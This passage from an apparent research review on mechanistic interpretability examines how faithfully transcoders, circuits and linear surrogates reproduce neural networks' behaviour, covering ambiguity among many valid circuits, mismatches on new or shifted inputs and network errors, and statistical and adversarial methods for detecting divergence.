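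They also traced which layers' features contributed to the most likely next token in Gemma 2 2B. With per-layer transcoders, the contributions built up steadily with depth. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of them came from the first two layers. This comparison is weaker than the one on GPT-2 because different groups trained the two sets of transcoders, using different set-ups.

The most concrete case is the text of the MIT software licence, which Gemma 2 has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the next word is "sell". The per-layer transcoders contain features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs in general. These features were active on 11 of 20 newly generated texts with such lists and on none of 20 control texts. Lowering their activations made Gemma 2 predict "selling" instead, and caused a similar change of verb form on a made-up licence. The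 cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these features. It reproduced the prediction almost purely by memorisation, through direct links from individual words to the answer.

The researchers accept that they cannot be sure which account is right. Gemma 2 may use a lookup table for the licence, in which case the per-layer transcoders have added steps that the network does not perform. The experiments on the made-up licence are evidence against this, at least for the verb features, because changing those features changed the network's own output on a text it could not have memorised.

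Later evidence is mixed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* gives preliminary evidence that, in two cross-layer transcoders, the features that write most to later layers least resemble any neuron in the network. But *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a cross-layer transcoder for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model whose activity did not concentrate in the early layers. This transcoder can distribute a fixed number of active features per token freely among the layers, and training concentrated them in the intermediate layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct. Concentration in the early layers is therefore not inevitable, although a transcoder with many active features in the middle layers could still skip steps.

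### Many circuits for one network

Training a transcoder produces one account of a network, but a search for circuits can find many. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found many in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by checking every possibility in networks small enough to allow it.

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every circuit in this network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning a logic gate to every neuron. This step is also ambiguous, because the gate depends on the cutoff above which a neuron's value counts as true. Suppose a neuron's values for the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The neuron computes OR with a cutoff of 0.2, copies the first input with a cutoff of 0.45, and computes AND with a cutoff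 of 0.7. Méloux and colleagues accepted every assignment that was consistent from layer to layer, which gave the 85 circuits 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

Starting from the algorithm did not single out one explanation either. They took two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate values. They tested each group by overwriting its neurons with their values from another input and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a combined total of 159 different placements in the network.

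As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network in this series had exactly one. Choosing the smallest circuit did not leave a single explanation. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, presumably because fewer neurons were unused, but did not remove the ambiguity.

The ambiguity also appears with richer data than XOR's four inputs. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Those layers were only three neurons wide, though, and the researchers could not enumerate circuits in the rest of the network, so the result is weak evidence about language models.

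*Which Circuit is it?* (2026), the series of blog posts on XOR subcircuits, tries to break such ties. The tests with noisy and stretched inputs didn't break the tie and sometimes gave conflicting results. When the network was trained without noise, one subcircuit held up better under noisy inputs and another did better on stretched ones. Subcircuit 34 came out slightly ahead in the tests that overwrote neurons.

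The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, transplants activity between runs on two different inputs to check whether the subcircuit or the rest of the network carries the answer from one run to the other. Several subcircuits scored perfectly on tests of the subcircuit's own effect. Only number 34 had the top score on tests of the rest of the network, which checked whether the remainder could restore the answer without the subcircuit and whether disturbing the remainder would destroy it.

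This decided which neurons belong in the explanation but not how they are connected. Number 34 has several versions with the same neurons but different connections, and all of them scored the same. The authors planned to study the network's weights next, because their tests on its activity might have reached their limit. The series had therefore found a preferred set of neurons but no unique circuit, even for a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each.

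### Alternative circuits in larger models

Exhaustive searches over whole circuits are impossible in language models, but Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, ran them over small groups of neurons. A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, which is few enough to test. The models were asked questions that take two steps, for example from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to the answer, Scar. Yavuz set the chosen neurons to the activity they have when the model answers only the first step. In 28 of 32 cases across three models, the model then favored the intermediate answer, such as Simba. Random groups of neurons never had this effect.

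In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone. A researcher who had found only one of them might have presented it as the mechanism. Such pairs were more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, which makes sense because a weak preference is easier to overturn. (Yavuz chose the dividing line for confidence after seeing some of the results.)

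Another of Yavuz's experiments shows why the usual checks aren't enough to conclude that neurons store facts. Switching off 12 neurons in a small Qwen model weakened its preference for the correct capital city by 27%. The effect carried over to new questions, and switching off random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' activity with the values it had on other capital questions left the answer practically unchanged. The neurons supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carry anything specific to the question.

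However, different circuits can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence of tokens twice and has to complete the second copy. They varied only how common the tokens were in the models' training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different but worked on each other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

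Repeated searches with equally common tokens also gave different circuits, so much of the variety came from the search itself. As a check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models that did use different components for two rules, and their tests detected the difference. On this reading, many of the alternative circuits are incomplete maps of one redundant mechanism, and none of them is the true circuit. That probably does not hold everywhere, since *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that the alternative circuits in its study were not functionally interchangeable.

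### Does the explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that having several explanations of the same network is not a problem. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it lets people predict or control the network or make decisions about it, and several explanations can do this equally well. They give the example of classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but yield identical predictions, and physicists accept both.

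This is a strong reply when the alternatives make the same predictions about everything that matters to the user. The circuits for copying rare and common tokens come close to this, and choosing the wrong one would do little harm. The lookup table for (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) does not, because it wrongly predicts that removing the second layer's neuron is harmless, even though it gives the right output on all 16 inputs. The two accounts of the MIT licence also make different predictions about text the model has never seen.

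Good predictions of a network's output cannot answer questions about its mechanism. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two systems, a network with feedback loops and a simple chain without any, that have exactly the same output probabilities for every input at a chosen delay. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay cannot distinguish them, however many trials are run. Recording a single internal unit distinguished them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

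A researcher may not need to choose between the candidates to answer such a question. If they all contain the same intermediate step, their other differences don't matter for a claim about that step. Bayat Makou and colleagues similarly recommend repeating the search for a circuit several times and keeping only the connections that most runs select. But this works only if the runs are not all biased in the same direction. Repeating the training of a cross-layer transcoder could produce the same kind of shortcut every time.

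## Measured agreement on tested and untested inputs

Researchers can keep a surrogate fixed, change the inputs and check whether its outputs still match the network's, even if they do not know the network's true steps.

### New arrangements of brackets

Friedman and colleagues appear to have run the first direct study of this kind. Their bracket network predicts which closing bracket comes next, and was trained on sentences with 20 types of bracket nested at most 10 deep. The first of its two layers seems to compute each position's nesting depth, and the second uses this to find the most recent unmatched bracket. The researchers scored only closing brackets at least 10 positions after their partners, which are the hard ones to predict.

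The second layer's attention has two simplified versions. The four-dimensional version keeps 4 of the original 32 dimensions, chosen using a sample of training sentences. The one-hot version, which involves no fitting to data, reads only from the position with the highest attention score, whereas the original takes a weighted average over many positions.

| Test sentences | Accuracy of the network | Four dimensions | One-hot attention |
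|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangements seen in training, with other bracket types | perfect | almost always the same prediction | faithful |
| New arrangements | nearly perfect | deviates considerably | faithful |
| Deeper nesting | about 75% | less faithful | slightly more accurate than the network |

Relying on the four-dimensional surrogate would lead someone to underestimate how well the network handles new sentences, and relying on one-hot attention would lead them to overestimate how well it handles deep nesting. One-hot attention had passed the test on new arrangements, so success on one kind of changed input did not guarantee success on another.

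When the reduced versions pick the wrong bracket, it is usually an even number of positions away from the right one. They preserve whether a bracket's depth is odd or even but represent the exact depth less precisely, which may be good enough for simple sentences. A version with eight dimensions also failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original network still succeeded. Friedman and colleagues suspect that the network represents greater depths partly along directions that hardly vary in the training data, so the simplification discards them.

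The number of possible bracket arrangements grows so fast with length that long sentences almost never repeat one, so the test set of familiar arrangements contains only sentences of at most 30 symbols. When the researchers drew fresh sentences from the training distribution, nearly all had new arrangements, and the results were almost identical to those for long sentences with new arrangements. The mismatch therefore occurred even on inputs like the training data, and an ordinary random sample would have exposed it. This case is closer to that of the physicist who measures only at multiples of 90° than to that of a network in a new environment.

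Friedman and colleagues think that fitting the four-dimensional simplification to a wider range of sentences might help close the gap in some cases. They doubt that it would always work, because a direction can account for little of the variance and still matter for new sentences. Keeping all 32 dimensions would reproduce the network exactly, so the mismatch comes from how many directions they kept, or which ones. Only a refit could show which explanation is right.

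### Code in other languages

The same researchers repeated the test on larger networks that predict the next character of computer code. They trained these on about 200,000 Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. Each network had 16 attention heads, and the researchers simplified one head at a time. They counted how often the prediction stayed the same for characters that the original network predicted correctly.

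Agreement was higher on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go, and the difference was statistically significant at every level of simplification. Nesting deeper than in the training data had reduced agreement in the bracket task, but it did not noticeably do so on Java functions. Friedman and colleagues suggest that code written by people contains other clues to which bracket comes next, so the prediction depends less on any one head.

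The gap also depended on what the network was predicting. It was small for spaces and Java keywords, and larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. For repeated names, simplifying one head that behaves like an induction head cut agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on other languages. The discarded dimensions seem to matter more when the network copies names in an unfamiliar language.

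These networks are tiny by current standards, and simplifying a whole circuit at once might produce larger gaps than simplifying a single head. The results show that such gaps exist, but they are a poor guide to how large the gaps would be in a modern language model.

### Circuits on variants of a task

Researchers usually find a circuit using prompts that all follow a few templates, then present it as the network's method for the whole task. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether such circuits also work when the templates change. They used GPT-2 small and two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on four tasks: choosing the right name in sentences about Mary and John, recalling which object is in which box, adding numbers, and continuing a repeated sequence.

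Each task had variants that differed in wording, difficulty or subject matter, such as three people in place of two, or single letters in place of names. There were 32 variants in all, each with 600 prompts for finding a circuit and 200 for testing it. The score compares the circuit's margin between the right answer and an alternative with the whole network's margin. The score is 1 if the circuit matches the network and 0 if the circuit does no better than a baseline with its components switched off.

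A circuit found on one variant transfers to another if it scores about as well there as that variant's own circuit. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, allowing for chance variation in the test prompts.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
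| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred both ways. But 101 of the 136 pairs come from the box task, so the overall result mostly reflects that task. Every circuit for repeated sequences transferred.

On the box task in Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on prompts about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. The circuits change gradually with position. Circuits for neighbouring positions share 60% to 76% of their combined connections, and those for positions one and eight share 41%. A researcher who tested the first circuit only on prompts about objects near the start of the list would probably see little sign that it does poorly on later ones.

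It is harder to tell whether the network uses a different mechanism for each variant. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that repeated searches can return different circuits for the same computation, and the allowance for chance in the test prompts does not cover this variation. A transfer in only one direction could also mean that one variant needs just part of the mechanism the other needs. Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs that failed in both directions as their best evidence for different mechanisms.

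They also searched for a single circuit on an equal mixture of two tasks. For addition and boxes in Llama-3.1-8B, each of the three circuits contained 5% of the network's connections.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit performs as well as each specialist on that specialist's task, and nothing in its scores indicates that it combines two mechanisms. The evidence is in its connections, of which about 15% are shared only with the addition circuit, 55% only with the box circuit and 28% with both. The mixed circuit therefore probably does not implement a single algorithm.

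The table also helps show whether a surrogate's form forces its mismatches. The addition circuit fails completely on boxes, but another circuit of the same size handles both tasks, so the failure comes from the prompts used in the search. In contrast, no choice of data can make an additive surrogate match XOR.

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts by which connections matter for each one, then searching for a circuit in each group. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, the method mostly separated the two variants, and in four it produced circuits that clearly specialised in different variants. Random sorting produced a visible boundary in two of the seven. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random sorting, so it works mainly where the differences are large.

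### Prompts that the network gets wrong

Changed inputs can also be rare cases within the test distribution, such as the network's mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) returned to GPT-2 small's choice between names and measured agreement separately for prompts the network answers correctly and those it answers incorrectly.

The tests covered one circuit that researchers had found by hand and three from automated searches, with the rest of the network switched off by holding it at its average activity. The circuits gave the same name as the network on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the network got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The choice is between two names, so whenever a circuit disagreed with a wrong answer, it gave the right one, which made it more accurate on these prompts but a worse explanation of the network.

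This is almost invisible in ordinary scores. The hand-made circuit preserved 95.6% of the average margin between the names but reproduced only 15.2% of the network's errors. In one test set of 26,000 prompts, the network made 225 errors, under 1%. At that rate, the circuit agrees with the network on about 99% of prompts, and a random sample of 100 prompts would contain about one error.

Zhang and colleagues then restored 63 combinations of an attention head and a position in the sentence that the hand-made circuit had left out. This raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Much of what produces the errors is therefore in attention heads that the original search had discarded.

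The rarity of errors cannot fully explain why a circuit reproduces a smaller share of a model's wrong answers than of its correct ones. On a set of hard science questions, a version of Google's Gemma was wrong on 38% of the examples used to find the circuit. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of its correct answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

Part of the gap arises because a network tends to make errors when its top two answers have nearly equal scores, and a small disturbance is then enough to change the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared right and wrong answers whose top two scores were equally close. For one Llama circuit on the science questions, agreement on correct answers dropped from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% for errors. The gap on the names task persisted after the same adjustment. Circuits do not always reproduce correct answers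 more often than errors. In a task about documenting Python code, one circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers.

### House prices outside the training range

*Faithful to What?* tested a linear surrogate for a network that predicts California house prices. The training data came from the middle 80% of incomes, where the surrogate's agreement with the network scored about 0.65. Agreement was about as good in the highest tenth of incomes but fell to 0.289 in the lowest tenth.

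| Incomes | Match with the network | Network's typical price error | Surrogate's typical price error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Not every shift in the inputs breaks the agreement between the surrogate and the network, and the network's accuracy can't be used to predict which shifts will. Among low-income homes, the network predicts prices nearly as well as in the middle range, but the surrogate no longer tracks it. Among high-income homes, the network predicts prices less accurately, but the surrogate still tracks it.

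*Faithful to What?* attributes the low score to strongly nonlinear behaviour of the network at low incomes. Lower variance in the network's outputs may also contribute. The score divides the surrogate's squared error by this variance, so if predicted prices vary less among low-income homes, an error of the same size lowers the score more. Fitting a new linear surrogate to those homes alone would show how much of the mismatch comes from the linear form.

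In the middle range, the surrogate misses about 35% of the variance because it is linear. It is already the best linear fit to the network there, so more data of the same kind would not help. This is one of the few measured mismatches clearly caused by the surrogate's form.

### Swapping one layer or all of them

Researchers often train each transcoder in a replacement model on activity from the intact network. Once they replace an early layer, the later transcoders receive activity that differs slightly from their training data. Ameisen and colleagues describe this activity as off-distribution.

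In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters by recording the rise in its loss. Loss is higher when the model gives the actual next token a lower probability. A rise of 0.1 means that this probability falls by about 10% on a typical token, and a rise of 1 means that it falls by about 63%.

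Replacing a single layer with a transcoder trained for that layer alone raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19. Replacing all four layers with the same transcoders raised it by 0.56 to 0.99. Four separate increases would add up to between 0.52 and 0.76, so most of the increase in this small model appears to be the sum of the single-layer increases, with some compounding across layers.

Bushnaq and colleagues found much larger failures when they trained all the transcoders together to match the model's final output. They trained one group with each transcoder receiving the activity that the intact model would have given it, and another with each receiving activity that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. They then tested each group on both kinds of input.

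| Training set-up | Rise in loss, same set-up | Rise in loss, changed set-up |
|---|---|---|
| One layer replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four replaced |
| All replaced, intact activity | as low as 0.18 | about 2.9 to 3.5 with earlier errors |
| All replaced, earlier errors included | as low as 0.32 | about 1.6 to 2.2 with intact activity |

A transcoder that computed exactly what its layer computes would do well in every set-up. Here, the later transcoders had instead learned to compensate for the errors of earlier ones. The group trained on activity with errors did badly even when it received the correct activity, because the errors it had learned to offset were missing. The text was the same, and the mismatch appeared only because each layer's inputs had changed.

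The same paper offers an alternative that splits each of the model's weight matrices into many simple pieces and uses only those that matter for a given input. During training, the method switches off the supposedly unneeded pieces, both at random and in the most damaging combinations it can find. With this method, the loss rose by 0.32 to 0.42 across all three set-ups. The best transcoders matched the model more closely in their own set-up, where the loss rose by about 0.2, but the alternative's looser match holds when conditions change.

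Replacing every layer does not always cause severe damage. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter model before and after it was trained to reason at length. They kept the MLPs from before this training and added a small transcoder to each of the 28 layers to supply the difference. With all layers replaced, the model's next token differed from the reasoning model's 9.2% to 13.6% of the time. The output probabilities always diverged less when only some of the layers were replaced.

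This robustness depended on how Hu and colleagues trained the transcoders. One part of the training objective penalised errors in mixed models, where some layers come from the original and others from the replacement. Without this penalty, each layer's activity still closely matched the original, but the outputs of partly replaced models became much worse. Their task was also easier than replacing whole MLPs, since most of the original computation was still in place.

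Measured agreement also depends on which layers and positions are replaced. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tested 12-layer image classifiers, which process an image as a set of patches plus one extra position that gathers information for the final answer. Replacing the last two layers had almost no effect. Replacing all the layers at every position cut accuracy on one set of images from 84.3% to 70.8%, but replacing them only at the extra position left accuracy practically unchanged. Testing only the last layers, or only the extra position, would have given little reason to expect the larger drop.

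The corrected replacement model from Ameisen and colleagues matches the network exactly on a single prompt, but it responds differently when the same change is made to the internal activity of both. One layer after the change, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers.

### Better reconstruction and worse replacement

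*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tests how far reconstruction and replacement can diverge, using a very simple alternative to transcoders. The researchers kept only the most active neurons at each layer, typically 32 to 128, and set the rest to zero.

On Gemma 3 4B, the pruned neurons initially had a reconstruction error above 1, which is worse than always giving the layer's average output. With a trained linear correction for each layer's output, the replacement model's next-token probabilities were closer to the original's than those of a transcoder-based replacement, although the transcoders still reconstructed individual layers much better. Further corrections improved layer reconstruction but not the final predictions. The other models tested showed the same pattern.

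Some of what a transcoder reproduces apparently has little influence on the network's final predictions, so someone who chose a surrogate by its reconstruction error could choose the wrong one. However, the researchers trained the linear correction partly to match those predictions, while transcoders usually learn only to reconstruct layers. Part of the neurons' advantage may come from this extra training. The experiment by Bushnaq and colleagues is a reason to check whether the advantage holds under changed conditions.

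### How often the next token matches

Published agreement rates for replacement models range from 50% to nearly 100%, largely because researchers measure them on different text. Ameisen and colleagues found 50% agreement on a test that left out easy tokens and the network's mistakes. Agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, which includes the easy tokens, but may be lower where the network makes mistakes.

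*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement between a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a replacement built from transcoders, tested on 50 prompts for each stage of a narrow task. The paper concludes that poor transcoders cannot explain why a certain kind of circuit was missing in this model. This conclusion is too strong, because a transcoder can match every output and still leave out a step in the model's computation.

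| Replacement model | Tokens tested | Same top token |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, 18-layer model | varied text, correct but uncertain predictions | 50% |
| Hu and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter model | 5 million tokens written by the reasoning model | 86.4% to 90.8% |
| *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, 0.6-billion-parameter model | 50 task prompts per stage | 98.7% |

A high agreement rate should also be compared with a baseline. Without transcoders, the model from before the reasoning training agreed with the reasoning model on 60.8% of tokens, because many tokens are easy to predict. Combining its MLPs with the reasoning model's other parts raised this to 71.5%. The transcoders from Hu and colleagues therefore account for roughly 15 to 19 percentage points of the agreement.

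The replacement model also wrote whole answers to mathematics and science problems, thousands of tokens long. This is a harder test, because any token that differs changes the input for every later token. The replacement typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy the model had gained from reasoning training. Retraining the full MLPs left about as large a gap, so the gap probably reflects the training data more than a limit of transcoders.

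### Which networks researchers have tested

In several of these experiments, the surrogate was more accurate than the network on some inputs. One-hot attention did better on deep nesting, the circuits often chose the right name when GPT-2 did not, and the linear surrogate predicted prices better at high incomes. A researcher who scored the surrogate against correct answers would have counted these mismatches as successes, since they can be detected only by comparing the surrogate's outputs with the network's.

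The experiments also rarely include refitting the same kind of surrogate on the changed inputs. Without a refit, we usually can't tell whether the surrogate's form made the mismatch unavoidable. The mixed circuits from Rai and colleagues come closest to such a refit, and there the mismatch could have been avoided without changing the surrogate's form.

Nearly all the networks are small or openly available, from a bracket model with 32 dimensions to open language models with up to 27 billion parameters. There is little evidence on commercial models. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on GPT-4 that replaced the activity of one layer with a reconstruction from 16 million features. The resulting model predicted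 text only about as well as GPT-4 had after 10% of its training. Both models are now several generations old, and neither figure measures the difference between familiar and changed inputs.

Chlenski and colleagues could compare GPT models with open models only by their outputs. Most of these experiments require access to a model's internal activity, so for the most capable systems, only the companies that own them can run such tests.

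## How to detect a divergence

Researchers found most of these mismatches because they already had an idea of which inputs to try. Someone with a new network and surrogate has to search for such inputs without that help, and needs to know what it means if they find none.

### What a passed test proves

Suppose a researcher draws 3,000 inputs at random from the test distribution, and the surrogate gives the same answer as the network on all of them. If the two disagreed on a fraction p of inputs, the probability of 3,000 matches would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.1%. The researcher can say with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is at most about 0.1%. If n random inputs produce no disagreement, the 95% bound is roughly 3/n.

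This holds only if the inputs are independent. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, reports that a pilot set of 128 prompts contained only 16 different ones, each repeated eight times. A perfect score on those 16 would bound the disagreement rate at 17%, compared with 2.3% for 128 independent prompts.

The bound also applies only to the test distribution. Suppose some inputs become up to 50 times as common in deployment as they were in the test. In the worst case, these are the inputs on which the surrogate is wrong, so the bound rises from 0.1% to 5%. Getting it back to 0.1% would take 150,000 test inputs. If deployment includes inputs that the test distribution never produces, no bound holds without further assumptions. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, make the same point about a network's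 accuracy on a new kind of data.

A surrogate's fidelity is easier to measure than a network's accuracy. Measuring accuracy on new inputs requires a correct label for each one, which may need an expert, while measuring fidelity only requires running the network on them. The hard part is deciding which inputs to try.

A random sample may contain very few inputs of an important kind, such as those the network gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues left two tasks out of their main study because the networks made only seven errors on one and five on the other. Even a circuit that reproduced all seven errors could still miss up to 35% of the network's errors on other inputs. A researcher who cares about errors has to collect enough of them and test the circuit on them separately.

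When the outputs are probabilities, the researcher measures the size of the gap on each input instead of counting disagreements. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calculates how many random inputs are needed to bound a high percentile of these gaps. With 59 inputs, the largest observed gap is at least as big as the true 95th percentile, with 95% confidence. The same guarantee for the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% confidence, takes about 31,000. But no number of random inputs bounds the largest gap over all inputs.

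### Searching for the worst inputs

A researcher can look for the inputs where surrogate and network differ most, instead of averaging over inputs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did this for three published circuits. One completes sentences like the one about Mary and John with the right name, one completes a range of years with a later year, and one predicts the next argument in a Python function's documentation.

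For each circuit, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts, making a million pairs. The corrupted prompts supply the activity of the switched-off components. They measured the gap by KL divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and has no upper limit.

| Circuit | Average gap | 99th percentile | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
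| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

In the worst case for the name circuit, Tiffany and Sean go to the house and Sean gives a basketball to someone. The network's top answer is "Tiffany", while the circuit's is "them". Six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Four of those six share one sentence about Erica and Justin, so the list alone is weak evidence, but the researchers report further support for the pattern.

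This test was harsher than the circuits' original tests because the corrupted prompt could mention a different place and object. When the two prompts shared these details, the average gaps were smaller, but the name circuit's gap on its worst pair was still more than 15 standard deviations above the average.

A large gap does not always mean a different answer. In the ten worst cases for the later-year circuit, its top answer always matched the network's. The gap was large because a range starting in a year like 1694 leaves only a few possible endings, while the corrupted prompt allowed nearly all endings.

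The main limitation of a search is that it covers only the inputs it can reach. The sentences in this study came from templates with eight possible objects, so the search could not have found a failure on a ninth object. A more active search starts from one input and repeatedly changes it to increase the difference between the surrogate's and the network's outputs. Comparing Jacobians can suggest where to start, since if the outputs are equal at an input but change at different rates, they will differ at nearby inputs. With an additive surrogate, a nonzero interaction contrast narrows the search to the four inputs in the contrast.

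A search that finds no divergence may have been too weak. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) describes searches for the inputs on which each of several models does worst. On the hardest task, which had 69 adjustable parameters, testing every model on the difficult cases found for the others raised the worst error found by a factor of 2.65 for one training method and by at most 1.58 for the methods it was compared with. It therefore makes sense to keep inputs on which earlier surrogates failed and test each new surrogate on them.

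A search can also be too strong, particularly one for the most damaging components to switch off. Bushnaq and colleagues consider a network that holds more circuits than it has neurons. The circuits idle on a given input each add a little noise, some positive and some negative, and most of it cancels. An unrestricted search could switch off only the circuits with negative noise. The positive noise would then add up and change the output, even though no idle circuit matters for that input. One way to prevent this is to look for a single set of components whose removal does damage on many inputs, since a set tuned to the noise on one input should do little damage on others.

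Circuit tests also differ in how much of the network they leave connected. Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that many studies keep all the outgoing connections of the chosen components, not just those the search identified. The circuit can then use connections outside the explanation, so it looks better than it is.

Zhang and colleagues show why adjusting a surrogate to remove the failures a search has found requires a control. They made a circuit for the name task reproduce more of GPT-2 small's errors by giving the switched-off components activity recorded on prompts the network gets wrong. But adding a constant to the wrong name's score reproduced at least as many errors, so the improvement is little evidence of how the network makes them. Restoring the missing attention heads did better than a similar control, which makes it a more convincing repair.

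### Training a rival

Rosenfeld and Garg's method addresses a slightly different problem. They have a classifier h, trained on one kind of data, and want to bound its error on a new kind of data for which they have inputs but no labels. For any other classifier h′, they define the disagreement discrepancy as

Δ(h, h′) = (disagreement on new inputs) − (disagreement on old inputs).

If h′ always gave the true label, its disagreement with h would be h's error. The error of h on new inputs is therefore its error on old inputs plus Δ(h, truth). The true labels of the new inputs are unknown, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a rival that agrees with h on old inputs and disagrees with it as much as possible on new ones. They then assume that Δ(h, truth) is no larger than Δ(h, rival). This is plausible because the true labels, unlike the rival's, were not chosen to disagree with h on new inputs.

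Suppose h is wrong on 5% of old inputs, and the rival disagrees with it on 2% of old inputs and 30% of new ones. Then h is wrong on at most 5% + (30% − 2%) = 33% of new inputs, plus an allowance for chance. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and 99% confidence, the allowance is about 3.4 percentage points.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 sets of image data, using rivals that were linear functions of the classifier's output scores. For classifiers trained in ordinary ways, the bound held in 98.9% of cases, but it was off by 15 percentage points on average. Four earlier methods were closer on average, but their estimates were at least as high as the true error in only 12% to 30% of cases. The bound held in only 75% of cases when the network had been trained to represent old and new inputs similarly, because the rival then could not separate the two as easily.

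Someone who can run the network can measure a surrogate's errors directly, so they do not need this bound. But a rival can also help show how far equally good surrogates could differ on new inputs. Rosenfeld and Garg did not propose or test the following adaptation of the method.

The researcher first fits a surrogate g. They then train a second surrogate g′ of the same form to match the network on the test inputs as well as g does, while disagreeing with g as often as possible on a collection of new inputs. Suppose the two surrogates give different answers on 30% of the new inputs. The network can agree with at most one of them on each of those inputs, so at least one surrogate is wrong on at least 15% of the new inputs. The researcher also learns which inputs to run the network on, which helps when running it takes a lot of compute or the collection is very large.

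In the bank's records, payments are in a foreign currency exactly when they go abroad, so a surrogate that flags large payments abroad and a rival that flags large payments in a foreign currency both match the network on those records. They give different results for a large payment sent abroad in domestic currency. Running the network on one such payment shows that the rival is right, because the network does not flag it.

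If no rival disagrees with g, that proves much less than a disagreement would. The additive surrogate x₁ + x₂ matches XOR on three of the four inputs. Any additive rival that matches XOR on those three is the same function, so both give 2 at (1,1), where XOR is 0. A rival of the same form as g can reveal where the data don't determine the output, but it may miss an error that no surrogate of that form can avoid while matching the tested inputs.

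Two papers from 2025 correct the way Rosenfeld and Garg train the rival. A disagreement rate changes in jumps, so training has to use a smooth formula in its place. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that with three or more classes, training with Rosenfeld and Garg's formula can produce the wrong rival, even with unlimited data. For example, in a problem with ten classes, an input might be 80% as common in the old data as in the new. Disagreeing on that input raises the discrepancy, so the best rival would disagree there, but the formula rewards agreement. With ten classes, this happens whenever the ratio is between about 56% and 100%.

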